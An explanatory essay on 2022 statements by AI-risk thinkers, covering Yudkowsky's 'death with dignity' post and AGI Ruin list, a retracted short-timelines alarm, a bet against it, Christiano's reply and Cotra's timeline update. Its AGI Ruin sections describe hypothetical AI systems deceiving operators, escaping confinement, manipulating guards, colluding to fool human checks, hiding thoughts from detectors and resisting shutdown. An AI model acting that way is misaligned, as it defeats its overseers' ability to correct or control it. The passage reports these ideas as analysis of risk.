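# Short-timeline and high-doom statements by AI-risk thinkers in spring and summer 2022

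## What was said between April and August 2022, and the terms needed to follow it

Between April and August 2022, several people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) said publicly that dangerous AI was nearer, or human survival less likely, than most of their colleagues believed. They were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend. Replies followed within days or weeks, and one of them was a bet. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI published several strong results in the same months. One of the warnings was an explicit reaction to these results, but it is less clear whether the others were.

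Most of the exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many of its readers also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. By 2022, AI was one of the movement's main concerns.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in California, made the two darkest statements. MIRI (2025) describes its long-standing concern as how to make the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence go well. The first statement was an April post with "death with dignity" in its title. The second, *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), appeared in June and listed his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano wrote a long reply to the list. Filan (2021) had introduced him on a podcast as a researcher at the Alignment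 Research Center who earlier ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team.

A shorter dispute began a week after the first of Yudkowsky's posts, when a LessWrong contributor alarmed by several new papers published *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The word "[RETRACTED]" was added to the title later. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet against it. Matthew Barnett wrote about AI forecasting on the same forum, and Tamay Besiroglu lists his interests as the economics of computing and broad trends in machine learning.

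The last of the main statements came from Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* put Open Philanthropy's funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. Cotra had written a long report for Open Philanthropy in 2020 on when AI would transform the world. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her estimated dates earlier.

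| Date in 2022 | Who | Statement | Claim in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Yudkowsky | The "death with dignity" post | Humanity will not solve alignment in time, and should work to improve very poor odds a little |
| By 8 April | A LessWrong contributor | The alarm post | There is a better than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI is three to seven years away |
| 9 April | Barnett and Besiroglu | The bet offer | They reject the alarm and will bet up to $1,000 against it |
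| 5 June | Yudkowsky | The list of lethalities | Nobody is on course to build a powerful AGI that leaves survivors |
| 19 June | Christiano | Reply to the list | Much of the danger is real, but near-certainty of death does not follow |
| Early August | Cotra | The two-year update | Her median date for transformative AI moves from about 2050 to about 2040 |

Two of the dates are the latest possible dates. The alarm post appeared no later than the afternoon of 8 April, when a reader linked to it in a comment. Cotra's update came no later than 3 August, when Stein-Perlman (2022) shared it with other effective altruists in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. The alarm also reached people outside the forum. That April, the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted it at length, noted that its author had already withdrawn it, and asked how anyone would know when it was time to stop.

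### The model results of those months

Later systems have long overtaken all seven results discussed here, which are now of interest for what a reader could have learned from them at the time. Most involve language models, which learn to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a text. Researchers describe the size of such a model by its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the number of tokens it trains on.

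DeepMind published Chinchilla at the end of March. Its researchers had found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, a model four times its size, with about the same amount of training computation. Cotra's 2020 report had relied on earlier work which found that the data a model needs grows as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. In August, Cotra described the new result as showing that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. A model with ten times the parameters would then need ten times the text, instead of about six times under the old rule.

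On 4 April Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's twenty. When Google's researchers prompted PaLM to write out its reasoning step by step, it solved 58% of a standard set of grade-school arithmetic problems, slightly more than the previous best system, which OpenAI had trained specially for the task. At the end of June Google released Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The largest Minerva, also with 540 billion parameters, solved about half the problems in MATH, a collection from school mathematics competitions. The previous best score was about 7%.

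Other groups at Google used language models as components of larger systems. SayCan, from early April, used a language model to help choose actions for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. For each of the robot's skills, the language model estimated how useful it would be for the request, and a separate model estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. The system then picked the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. The robot carried out roughly six in ten of about a hundred instructions. Socratic Models, also from early April, was a method for joining existing models of images, sound and text by passing written descriptions between them. The combined models could caption pictures and answer questions about video without further training.

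OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generated images from written descriptions, on 6 April. It had about 3.5 billion parameters, fewer than the first DALL-E of January 2021, but human judges comparing the two models' images found DALL-E 2's more photorealistic nearly nine times out of ten. On 12 May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network with only 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of them.

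The alarm post was a reaction to four of these results, PaLM, SayCan, Socratic Models and DALL-E 2, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022). Yudkowsky published the "death with dignity" post on 1 April, before Google announced PaLM and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so those announcements did not prompt it, though he may have heard rumours. His June list, *AGI Ruin*, came after Gato, but the examples in its opening items are AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught Go and chess program of 2017, and AlphaFold 2, its protein-structure program of 2020. Christiano replied before Minerva appeared. Of the people in the table, only Cotra wrote after all seven results had been published.

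### Near, and catastrophic

Two claims recur in these statements: that AGI is near, and that it will probably be a catastrophe. They are easy to confuse, but a person can hold either without the other. For example, one person may expect AGI within ten years and think its builders will manage it tolerably well, while another may expect it in sixty years and think it will kill everyone.

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or some similar event, arrives. For example, Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten. When people quote a single year, they usually mean the median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance of arrival. "Short timelines" means that much of the probability falls in the next several years, though speakers differ on how many years that covers.

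Some of the disagreement about dates in 2022 was about which event the date was for. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she gave a measurable version of this: AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The alarm post forecast "extremely dangerous levels of capability" but gave no test for them. Barnett and Besiroglu chose seven events that an outsider could check, including high scores on particular examinations and a robot that can unload a dishwasher, and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a set date. Barnett later explained that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on a handful of benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy, so he could think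 AI might meet the benchmarks within a few years without thinking AGI was close.

The claim about catastrophe has its own number. A person's probability of doom is the probability he or she gives to AI killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. Speakers attach different conditions to this figure as well. It may cover this century or all of time, and it may be the chance of catastrophe outright or the chance given that someone builds AGI. A little arithmetic shows how much the condition matters. Ignoring any delay between arrival and disaster, the chance of an AGI catastrophe by 2040 is

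*chance of AGI by 2040 × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.*

A person who gives a 50% chance to advanced AI arriving in the next two decades, and a 10% chance to catastrophe if it does, puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 5%. A person who gives 10% to the arrival and 90% to catastrophe if it happens puts it at 9%. The second person has a much longer timeline but is more worried about the next two decades.

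The alarm post, the bet and Cotra's update are mainly about dates, while Yudkowsky's two posts and Christiano's reply are mainly about danger. In the June list, Yudkowsky attributes most of the lethality to the "first critical try", the first operation of a system capable enough that a failure of alignment would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. That argument does not depend on when such a system is built. The alarm post linked a claim about dates to one about danger, but its author separated them in the retraction of 10 April. He or she stood by the stated chance of roughly human-level AI, but no longer thought it clear that a system built in this way could rapidly improve itself, which had been the main reason for the alarm.

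The two claims may still depend on each other, since less time before AGI arrives means less time to solve alignment. Showing how strong that link is requires a separate argument.

### How evidence moves a belief

The people in this exchange mostly discussed evidence in terms taken from Bayes' rule in probability theory. The prior view is what a person believed before seeing a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly that evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival, by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is.

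Suppose someone gives 20% to the belief that AGI will arrive within ten years, and a new result appears that is twice as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. Imagine 100 equally plausible worlds. The belief holds in 20 of them and fails in 80. Say the result turns up in half of the worlds where the belief holds, which makes 10, and in a quarter of the worlds where it fails, which makes 20. The person now knows that he or she lives in one of those 30 worlds, and the belief holds in 10 of them, so the probability has risen to 33%. The calculation is quicker in odds, because the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

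*(20 / 80) × 2 = 1 / 2, or one chance in three.*

The same result takes a person who started at 2% only to about 4%, and a person who started at 90% to about 95%. All three have reasoned correctly from the same paper but still disagree widely. Cotra used the same measure in her August update, describing the rise in her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to about 35% as a likelihood ratio of about three.

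A result is evidence for short timelines only if it was less likely under long timelines. How impressive it is does not enter the formula directly. A robot that follows spoken instructions may astonish everyone who watches it, but if people who expect AGI in ten years and people who expect it in fifty would both have predicted such a robot by 2022, the likelihood ratio is one and nobody should change their estimate. Judging a result therefore requires knowing what people with long timelines had expected by that date.

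The formula also shows that people can reach the same probability in different ways. Someone who said "33%" in April 2022 may have held 20% in March and then seen evidence with a ratio of two, or may have held 33% for years and found nothing new in the spring's papers. Readers who commented under the alarm post reacted differently to the same week's news. One had expected AGI in 60 to 90 years about fifteen years earlier, then in 40 to 60 after AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a leading professional in 2016, and in 15 to 30 after OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. By April 2022 this reader put 80% of the probability between 2 and 15 years, and wrote that the latest news had reinforced the belief but was not a surprise. Another reader granted that PaLM pointed to faster progress in language models over the next few years, but still put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 10%, because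 many fields have far less data than language does. A third pointed out that the forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, had hardly changed in those weeks.

The first of these readers had a prior view in April 2022 that came from earlier evidence, including AlphaGo and GPT-2, and it could have been better founded than a fresh reaction to a week of announcements. A prior view should therefore not be treated as a prejudice. People also change their numbers without any new result, by thinking harder about what the numbers measure. Cotra's revision came partly from this kind of rethinking. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, which is a lower bar than the one she had used in 2020. Publication dates are also a poor guide to when beliefs changed, since a person may post in April what they concluded years before.

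The date of each statement does not show whether the author changed their view because of what the laboratories published in 2022 or was stating a view they already held.

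## Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post

Yudkowsky opens with the conclusion that humanity will not solve alignment, will not even try very hard, and will not put up much of a fight. Since he regards survival as out of reach, he proposes aiming instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He says little about why alignment is so hard, a subject he left for his June list. Most of the post is about how people who already expect the worst should think and behave.

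### Why he expected no rescue from existing research

He began with the people trying to solve alignment. He wrote that MIRI had not solved it, but at least knew that it hadn't. He called Christiano's schemes incredibly complicated and said they had no chance of working in real life before DeepMind destroyed the world. He thought Chris Olah, known for studying what happens inside neural networks, was doing worthwhile work, but too slowly.

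Yudkowsky imagines how Olah's work would fail. Someone at DeepMind inspects a system that has been training for twenty days and finds highly speculative signs that it might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they should do, and nobody can tell them, because noticing that a system may be planning to kill you does not show you how to build one that won't. The managers let the project continue because they can't be certain that the system really has the intention, competing projects are close behind, and nothing will help anyway if the gloomy prophecies are true. The warning sign soon disappears.

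In Yudkowsky's scenario, the managers are neither wicked nor stupid, and better ones would not change the outcome. If DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to build the fatal system perhaps a year later. The scenario assumes that research on interpreting neural networks continues at its existing pace and that any warning will come without a remedy. Yudkowsky gives no reason in the post to accept either assumption.

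Yudkowsky names laboratories, people and research programmes in the post, but no AI models, and he cites no model results from 2022. The AI systems he describes are hypothetical. He also gives no date for AGI, though he mocks the "very serious people" who say that it is thirty years away and that thirty years is plenty. It is therefore unclear from the post whether Chinchilla, which DeepMind had published a few days earlier, influenced his views.

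### Dignity as log odds

"Dignity" sounds like a matter of bearing, but Yudkowsky gives it a unit of measurement, humanity's log odds of survival. The log odds are simply the logarithm of the odds:

*log odds = log₂ (chance of survival / chance of extinction)*

With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. The table lists four changes that are each worth about one bit.

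| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in log odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1 to 999, then 1 to 499 | 1 bit | 0.1 |
| 10% to 18% | 1 to 9, then 2 to 9 | 1 bit | 8 |
| 50% to 67% | 1 to 1, then 2 to 1 | 1 bit | 17 |
| 90% to 95% | 9 to 1, then 18 to 1 | 1 bit | 5 |

Yudkowsky pictured the chance of survival as an S-shaped curve that rises as humanity makes progress on the problem, steeply around 50% but very little near 0% or 100%. He thought Earth was far down the flat lower end, where even good work barely changes the percentage. On a scale of log odds the curve becomes a straight line, so the same progress adds the same amount at any point. In his joke about doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", both figures are small positive chances rounded to zero.

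Ten bits would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to slightly better than even. Yudkowsky had an imagined reader ask whether humanity might then survive, and he answered that in principle it might. But he expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each, and he expected bad news to take other bits away.

The simplest reason to work for a tenth of a percentage point improvement in humanity's chance of survival is that, with about eight billion people alive, it is worth eight million lives in expectation, before counting any later generation. The forum post *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* ("EU" is expected utility) makes this case and credits the thought to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Even if humanity is probably doomed, the expected value of trying hard is enormous because the future at stake is so large.

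Yudkowsky's own argument is about the possibility of being wrong. A person might put the chance of survival at 0.1%, but allow a 1% probability that they have misunderstood something basic and the true chance is 50%. A project worth one bit in both cases would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival if they are right and nearly 17 if they are wrong. Weighted by probability, these gains are about 0.10 and 0.17 points, so more than half of the project's expected value comes from the case they consider only 1% likely. This is roughly why Yudkowsky says that humanity's ability to use an unexpected hope will depend on how much dignity it has already earned. He warns readers not to count on such a hope because surprises tend to make hard problems harder, just as a fundamental mistake about rocketry usually makes a rocket explode sooner and rarely halves the fuel it needs.

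Christiano disagreed with most of the factual claims and disliked most of the words, but he liked the measure. He imagined a big success in alignment research that halved his own estimate of the risk, from 20% to 10%. The same success might take Yudkowsky from 99% to 98%. One man has cut the risk in half and the other by a hundredth, so they seem to disagree about the value of the work. In log odds, each has gained about one bit. Christiano also gave a condition under which this should happen. Say that humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research passes some threshold, and that the quality it will reach is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fat tails. Then, apart from the choice of unit,

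*log odds of survival = (expected quality − quality needed) / spread of the distribution.*

An optimist and a pessimist will disagree about the quality needed, but if they agree about the spread, a given improvement in expected quality adds the same number of bits for both.

As a final goal, though, log odds can lead to bad choices. One commenter compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better because its average chance is 0.55%, but its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the certain 0.5%, so someone maximising log odds would choose the worse option. Such a person might also avoid learning how bad things are. A reply in the same thread defended log odds as a short-term rule by comparing it to betting. A gambler who expects many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because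 losing would leave nothing to bet with. In the same way, people can try to gain bits while survival is very unlikely and more opportunities will come, but in the long run only the plain probability matters. This seems right, and it makes dignity a way of choosing the next piece of work and staying motivated, with survival still the goal.

### Against comforting assumptions, panic and lies

The second half of the post is a dialogue with imagined questioners. One of them has a clever scheme for saving the world and proposes to act as if it will work, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. Yudkowsky rejects this argument for several reasons, although it looks like sound reasoning about expected value, since a choice that makes no difference in the doomed cases should depend only on the other cases.

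Yudkowsky thinks that people who assume the bad news away are mistaken about what a surviving world would look like. Favourable surprises do happen, but any particular one that someone picks in advance probably won't. He thinks the people able to use a surprise will be those who kept an accurate view of their situation, because the others will have stopped looking in the right places.

Yudkowsky also says that people use this argument repeatedly. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. After three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a situation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He says that the argument, if it were ever valid, would justify only one improbable assumption in a lifetime, and that the people who use it don't keep count.

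The schemes are also less likely to work than they seem. Yudkowsky expected alignment to resemble rocket prototyping or computer security, where things go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. He would give a plan that seemed certain to work in theory perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and a plan that seemed 40% likely no chance at all. He gave no data for these figures, which are the weakest part of the case, but a milder discount would also rule out most long shots. Finally, desperate schemes do harm by drawing effort away from work that would be useful in the world as it is, and their inventors have already learned to dismiss objections.

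Yudkowsky's case against panic is partly practical. He argues that someone who runs through the streets wailing makes belief in the danger look like a lack of self-control, which leaves everyone who shares the belief in a worse position if a real chance appears. He accepts breaking down in private, at home or with a trusted friend.

Yudkowsky argues that lying to keep people calm fails for a related reason. If good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. If someone then found a way out, the people who needed to act together would include those who had been deceived, and they would have no reason to believe the new story. He concedes that speaking plainly may drive some readers to do foolish things, but writes that he had tried for a while to avoid frightening people and that, like everything else he had tried, it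 had not particularly worked.

Yudkowsky extends this to any serious breach of ethics. He says that people who expect failure should be especially unwilling to commit one, because they would be giving up their principles for a plan that won't save anyone. That reason would not restrain someone who was confident their plan would succeed. His argument about trust would apply to that person too, because it does not depend on the odds of success.

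### What was a joke

The post was dated 1 April, and its full title announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". In the last exchange, a questioner asks whether it was all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then adds that it may be a preview of what he will need to say later. When the questioner presses him on which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true and let nothing else influence the decision.

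Many readers could not tell how much of the post Yudkowsky meant seriously. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, clarified this in a comment that he first showed to Yudkowsky and to Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who both endorsed it. Bensinger wrote that only the title and the answer to that last question were jokes, and that the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, no more exaggerated than usual, although "0%" was a loose way of speaking. The title was a joke because a high probability of doom is a belief, and an organisation can't adopt a belief as its strategy.

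To prevent misreadings, Bensinger also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its staff to share the outlook or the slogan, and would become more hopeful if the situation improved. He acknowledged that much of its research leadership thought success very unlikely and planned accordingly, but said that opinion among the staff was more varied.

Yudkowsky had used the phrase before. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he said that preparing for an unknown miracle probably meant trying to die with more dignity on the course he expected events to take. By "miracle" he meant a favourable surprise that broke his model of the situation, not necessarily a one-in-a-million event.

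The post's mixture of joking and seriousness caused problems for some readers. One commenter told Bensinger that some people working on alignment felt "hung out to dry" because Yudkowsky seemed to think nearly all their approaches would fail, but had not said whether they should quit, join MIRI or do something else. Bensinger suggested, among other things, trying new approaches to alignment, finding ways to build AI systems that people can understand, and working out in advance what a favourable surprise might look like. He also wanted teams with the skills to run large machine-learning experiments at short notice, in case someone found an idea worth testing.

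### Whether the framing helped people work

A later post, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, separates the questions of what someone who expects the worst should believe, do, pay attention to and feel. The most prominent objections to "death with dignity" were about attention and feeling, not Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds.

The best-known comment, by a user called AI_WAIFU, begins with an obscenity. AI_WAIFU refused to adopt the goal of helping humanity die with dignity, whatever the odds or the best course of action, because emotionally it amounted to giving up. AI_WAIFU argued that someone with that goal would not fight as hard, and would not want to look back on it if humanity survived. Bensinger replied that both attitudes had dangers. He said Yudkowsky was guarding against people losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU against people losing motivation. Because minds differ, he advised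 readers to try several framings and keep whichever worked for them.

The user landfish offered a replacement for "death with dignity" in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, which appeared within about ten days. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, an "out" is a lucky draw that would let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out which draws could save the game, and plays as if one of them will come. For the sake of argument, landfish accepted that humanity was very probably doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, and said the two strategies were identical except in their connotations. An internet search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and landfish found this association demotivating. A leading alignment researcher had also told landfish that Yudkowsky's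 constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their own motivation.

Several readers thought the card game was a dangerous model. A *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed, and it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves alignment. The metaphor also implies that only winning matters. A drastic measure may be worth a great deal of suffering if it improves the odds by 2% and not worth it if it improves them by 0.02%, but a player concentrating on outs is unlikely to ask which it is.

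Landfish answered that nobody should bet on something improbable because it is comforting, but that any successful plan would probably need several things to go right. A researcher could reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the rest would come together in time. Yudkowsky's argument against comforting assumptions does not rule this out, because the researcher need not believe that the plan will succeed. One reader defended "dignity" on similar grounds. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people can't rank plans by that chance, but they may still see that one is saner and more careful than another, just as a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are can still tidy the code.

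The evidence about the post's effect on motivation is all anecdotal, and it is mixed. One reader wrote that the post, together with a technical report on alignment, had convinced them that nobody knew what to do and that they should try to solve the problem themselves. Another said they were going drinking, and a third had read it in tears and asked for guidance on mental health. Bensinger thought "play to your outs" would not have made people face a grim situation, but he expected many of those who had faced it to do better work by thinking about outs from day to day. He had needed a period of mourning himself but did not want to work in that mood.

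## Yudkowsky's list of lethalities

*AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2022, gives the reasons missing from his April post in 43 numbered items and three preliminary remarks. He called it a poorly organised list of individual rants, and said he had published it because several attempts at something better had failed. The items still form a single argument. Yudkowsky argues that somebody will have to align a very powerful system, against a deadline and without being able to learn from a failed attempt, then explains why he expects them to fail.

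### What he claimed

Yudkowsky set a low bar for alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that did one sufficiently large and useful job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counted the problem as solved if anyone survived. He did not ask for a proof of safety or for a system that shares every human value. He claimed that, with the techniques available at the time, humanity was not on course to get even a significant chance of meeting that bar.

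He thought almost all the difficulty lay in reaching this bar, and that a team that brought the risk of extinction down from near certainty could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. This roughly fits the log odds in his April post, since raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 50% takes about ten bits and raising it from there to 95% takes only about four more.

He also said that nothing on the list was impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. He compared the situation to the history of activation functions, the formulas that the units of a neural network apply to their inputs. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes training signals poorly through many layers,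 before researchers found and adopted the ReLU. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, which is simpler and works much better. Yudkowsky expected the builders of the first dangerous AGI to be using the equivalent of sigmoids.

Yudkowsky took two ideas for granted. Orthogonality is the thesis that a system can combine high intelligence with practically any goal, so making it more capable does not make it kind. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different goals will have reasons to do some of the same things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If both are true, a powerful system that does not value human life would have a reason to remove people, because they use resources and might interfere.

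### From superhuman ability to a single try

Yudkowsky began by claiming that AI would not stop near human ability. AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games, so a lack of human teachers need not hold an AI back. He added that, in theory, a learner needs very little evidence. Each bit of unexpected information can rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability, so a perfect learner could narrow a million equally likely hypotheses to one with about twenty bits. Humans are far less efficient. He thought that a system far above human ability could use the internet and a few unwitting helpers to acquire its own technology, and could then kill everyone before they knew they were in a conflict.

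Yudkowsky argues that if developers decided not to build such a system, this would only buy time, because the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Agreement among the most powerful developers would postpone the deadline, but removing it would require halting all hardware and software progress worldwide.

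Yudkowsky argues that building something weak and safe doesn't help either, since others can still build something strong. His example of a careless rival is again Facebook's AI laboratory, this time only six months behind. He concludes that somebody must use an early AGI to stop all the other projects. He calls this a pivotal act, and his example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems. He says he does not advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of the power an AGI would need. He declined to name acts he considered more realistic because they were too far outside acceptable opinion.

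The argument also depends on the premise that no "pivotal weak act" exists. Yudkowsky says that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every other project. His main reason is that the people who want to prevent a dangerous AGI can't do so now, because their opponents are roughly as capable as they are. They would need a system that can do things they could not work out themselves. They also could not give it only the useful abilities, because a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He concludes that a system capable of a pivotal act is also capable of killing everyone, and that its builders must rely on its design to prevent this, as nuclear reactor operators rely on active controls to prevent a meltdown.

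The first time anyone runs such a system is the first critical try. This could happen before anyone intends it, for example if a system is clever enough to escape onto the internet or manipulate the people who talk to it. Yudkowsky grants that researchers can first gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. But those systems differ from the dangerous one, and once it is running nobody can correct a sufficiently bad mistake. He says that either having only one try or having a deadline with unlimited safe tries would alone be a grave threat by historical standards. He expected humanity to have only one try and a deadline.

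### Why safe training might not carry over

Engineers usually train an AI system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it to score better. They can't do this with actions that would kill them, so they must train the system in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in conditions a distributional shift. Cost is another reason the system must be trained in conditions unlike those in which it will be used. A project can run a million cheap simulations, but it can't fail a thousand times at a pivotal act, because other people would notice.

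Yudkowsky expects new problems to appear after the leap in capability. A system might behave well to deceive its operators, but only once it is clever enough to see why it should. He guesses that deception falls near the middle of superintelligence's problems in how early it appears. If so, roughly half of them will first appear after systems have begun to deceive. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one and reproduce it accurately enough for the solutions to carry over. A system trained on a toy version of the chance to overthrow its makers might learn to behave well only in that setting.

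He also expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time, when AI capabilities rise quickly. He cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives leave behind. Hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough for a long time, but then technology advanced much faster than selection could respond, and people invented contraception.

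Yudkowsky uses the same example to argue against assuming that a system will want whatever its training rewards. Natural selection in effect applied a simple and exact loss function (the formula that scores a system's errors during training) for millions of years, yet it produced people who care about food, sex and friendship, hardly any of whom try to maximise their genetic fitness. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment. Yudkowsky adds that nobody has a general method for giving a trained system a particular goal or for checking that it has that goal. Training acts on outward behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training.

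Yudkowsky thinks outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right loss function, is also unsolved. If people reward a system for outcomes they approve of, it can earn a high score by doing good work, deceiving them, or taking control of the reward, and the score alone doesn't show which it did. No pattern of pixels from a webcam guarantees that the world outside the picture is safe. Even honest ratings contain systematic human errors, so a system that learned to predict the ratings perfectly would also learn the errors.

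The central claim of this part of the list, in item 21, is that capabilities generalise further than alignment. A system that misunderstands physics will make bad predictions, and training will fix them in a way that also helps with other problems. Nothing similarly corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training case but differs from it elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence works because of a fairly simple common structure, and that alignment has no such simple core for training to find.

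Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of building a safe AGI. One is to give it exactly the values that people would hold if they knew more and had thought longer, so that it needs no supervision. He considers this far too complicated for a first attempt. The other is to build a corrigible system, which does not share all human values but lets people correct it or switch it off. He thinks this is somewhat easier but still out of reach, because a system with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. MIRI had looked for a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to bring it about, and had not found one. He compares making a powerful reasoner corrigible to training a system that has grasped arithmetic to believe that 222 plus 222 makes 555. The system might give that answer in training, but new sums would soon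 undermine the belief.

### Inspecting and containing a system

If training can't guarantee good goals, people might look inside the system for bad ones. Items 25 to 33 explain why Yudkowsky expected little from this. In 2022 researchers could map which words a language model attended to, but could not tell whether it was planning to kill anyone. He adds, as in the DeepMind scenario of his April post, that finding such a plan would not show anyone how to build a system without one.

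Yudkowsky also argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts rewards a system for hiding bad thoughts as well as for having better ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems are aligned, and a detector passes all of those and 5% of the other 900. The 45 misaligned systems that pass make up 31% of the remaining systems, down from 90%. That is a great improvement, but if the detector always misses the same kind of system, using it again removes none of the 45. A training process that keeps searching for systems that pass will also find more of that kind. This argument supports caution about training on the detector's output, but leaves open how much people could learn by using the detector only for inspection.

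Yudkowsky argues that people can't reliably check an AGI's plan for a pivotal act, because the plan's value comes from the AGI knowing something they don't. If they could foresee all the plan's consequences, they could probably have devised it themselves. A system that understands its situation can also mislead them, including about how much it understands. He also argues that training a system only on human writing would not make it think like a person, because words record only the surface of human thought. He expects a system that imitates people very well to do so by some alien method.

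Three more items deal with playing AIs off against each other and with keeping one in confinement. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent systems with different goals could inspect one another's code, make binding deals and share the proceeds without including humans. If one of them checks another's designs, the designer can offer it a share of the future in return for its approval. He thinks confinement fails because the people guarding the system are part of its environment and understand their own minds poorly. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the plans of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. He expects a superintelligence to find equally baffling ways of influencing people.

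### A field without a plan

The last seven items are about people. In an ordinary science, optimistic beginners try hard problems, fail and become cautious veterans. Yudkowsky's example of this optimism is the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers expected to make significant progress on machine language or reasoning in one summer. Alignment would have no veterans if the first serious failure killed everyone. He therefore urges researchers to adopt a veteran's pessimism in advance, since they can predict that experience would teach it to them.

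Yudkowsky thought the AI safety field was making no real progress and could not recognise progress if it happened. He said people had entered it to work on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish papers. He expected a billion dollars of funding to produce mostly noise. Hiring famous scientists would not solve this, he argued, because they had proved themselves in subjects where good results are easy to tell from bad ones. He preferred to pay large sums for good work after it was done. He also complained that nobody else had written such a list in the five years he had been too busy to write it, and that no organisation had a plan without obvious holes.

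These items are the least developed part of the argument. Yudkowsky names no failed project and gives no measure of progress, so readers who rated the field's work more highly would find little reason to change their minds. He concedes that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

### Soares's "sharp left turn"

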